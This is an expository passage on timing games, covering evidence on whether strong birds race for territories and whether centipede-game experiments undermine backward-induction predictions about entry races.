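Strong birds could arrive first even without a race for territories. If a bird in good condition can travel earlier at less risk, its own best date may be earlier, and it would arrive first even if every territory were the same. The blackcap and swallow results fit this explanation as well as they fit Kokko's game, and a study that ranks birds by condition and arrival date can't distinguish the two explanations.

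Changing the condition of one bird at a time could test whether birds race to arrive first. In Kokko's game, the stronger bird's arrival date depends on how early its closest rival would be willing to arrive. If researchers fed only the stronger bird before migration, it should arrive on the same date as before, but arriving that early should harm it less. If they fed only the weaker bird, but not enough to make it the stronger one, the stronger bird should arrive earlier. If the birds were not racing, feeding one would change its own arrival date but not the other bird's.

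This experiment would work within one season only if the birds noticed the change in their rivals. If arrival dates are inherited habits that suit the average rival, feeding the runner-up would not immediately affect the leader. Researchers would then have to compare populations that have similar weather and food but have long differed in crowding. The race should have made birds in the more crowded populations arrive earlier and closer together.

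Studies of firms face a similar problem, because a profitable market attracts both early entrants and many rivals. The drive-in study avoids part of this problem, because profitability alone would make early entry more likely as markets grow, without an extra effect in mid-sized markets. Hill and Stein found that promising projects were less rushed and lost less quality when the researchers' jobs gave less weight to publishing first. If promising structures were just easier to finish quickly, the researchers' jobs should have made less difference.

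### Do real players reason backwards?

The best-known evidence against backward induction comes from centipede games. In McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), most games started with piles of 40 and 10 cents. Two players took turns, and each could either end the game by taking the larger pile and leaving the other player the smaller one, or pass, which doubled both piles. The game lasted at most four or six moves. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first player takes the larger pile immediately, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games.

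The first player can take 40 cents immediately. If the first player passes and the second takes, the first gets 20 cents. If the second player passes too, the first can take 160 cents. Passing is therefore better on average if the chance that the second player passes is above one in seven, and second players passed more than half the time. A first player who knew how other people play should have passed, even with a perfect understanding of backward induction.

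It is harder to explain why second players pass. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain their results by assuming that about 5% of players are altruists who always pass, and that selfish players pass for a while because they might be facing one. But in a later experiment by Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, the pot stayed the same size and only the shares changed, so passing didn't increase the players' combined payoff. Many still passed, which mistakes can explain but altruism can't easily.

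*Endogenous Barriers to Learning (2023)* applies a model of imperfect learning to this constant-pot game and compares the model's predictions with two sets of experimental results. Players choose better replies with experience, but some error persists. In the six-move game, the model predicts that players most often stop at once, because with so few moves each has a strong incentive to undercut the other even early on.

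It is unclear whether people who are better at looking ahead stop earlier in the centipede game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, reported that every chess grandmaster they tested stopped at the first opportunity. Levitt, List and Sadoff, in *Checkmate*, then tested 16 grandmasters, and none did. The first result is poor evidence that expert reasoning leads to equilibrium play.

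In the Canadian entry game, students who moved in steps entered at once. This confirms the equilibrium outcome but doesn't show that they used backward induction. They didn't need a long chain of reasoning, because immediate entry was the better choice whether the rival entered at once or planned to wait. By the game's formula, a student who entered at once against a rival who planned to wait got about 51 points, compared with 36 if both waited for the best joint date. Against a rival who also entered at once, entering gave 20 points and waiting gave 18.

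Other timing games don't require backward induction. Brunnermeier and Morgan point out that traders in a clock game have no commonly known date from which to reason backward. In the race with secret costs, a player needs only a threshold, and most of the students chose good ones. The failure of backward induction in centipede games is therefore weak evidence against the predictions for these races.

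One reply is Osborne's interpretation of equilibrium as learned habit. Experiments by Rapoport and colleagues with a three-player centipede game support this for high stakes, where play moved towards equilibrium over repeated rounds. The students with secret costs, however, showed no clear movement towards it. Using a simple rule lost them less than a cent a round, so they had little to learn from. Players are likely to correct expensive mistakes first, which fits Rosenthal's suggestion that they err more often when errors lose them little.

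For animals, natural selection can take the place of learning, but it needs time and fairly stable conditions. The red-backed shrikes settled more than three days earlier in newly created forest clearings than on farmland, although they bred less successfully in the clearings. They seem to have raced for the worse habitat because the cues that once identified good sites no longer did. An equilibrium based on the territories' true values would predict the opposite order of settlement.

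Another reply is that people do reason only a few steps ahead, but this does the most damage to predictions that depend on a long chain of reasoning. In a level-k model, the simplest players choose at random, and players at each higher level respond to the level below. García-Pola and colleagues (2020), in *Non-equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, found that most players fitted either this kind of model or one in which players respond to each other with errors. Kokko's game with two birds needs only two steps, the weaker bird's response and the stronger bird's choice of date. A cascade through a hundred territories needs about a hundred, so its exact dates deserve much less trust unless learning or selection can produce the same behaviour.
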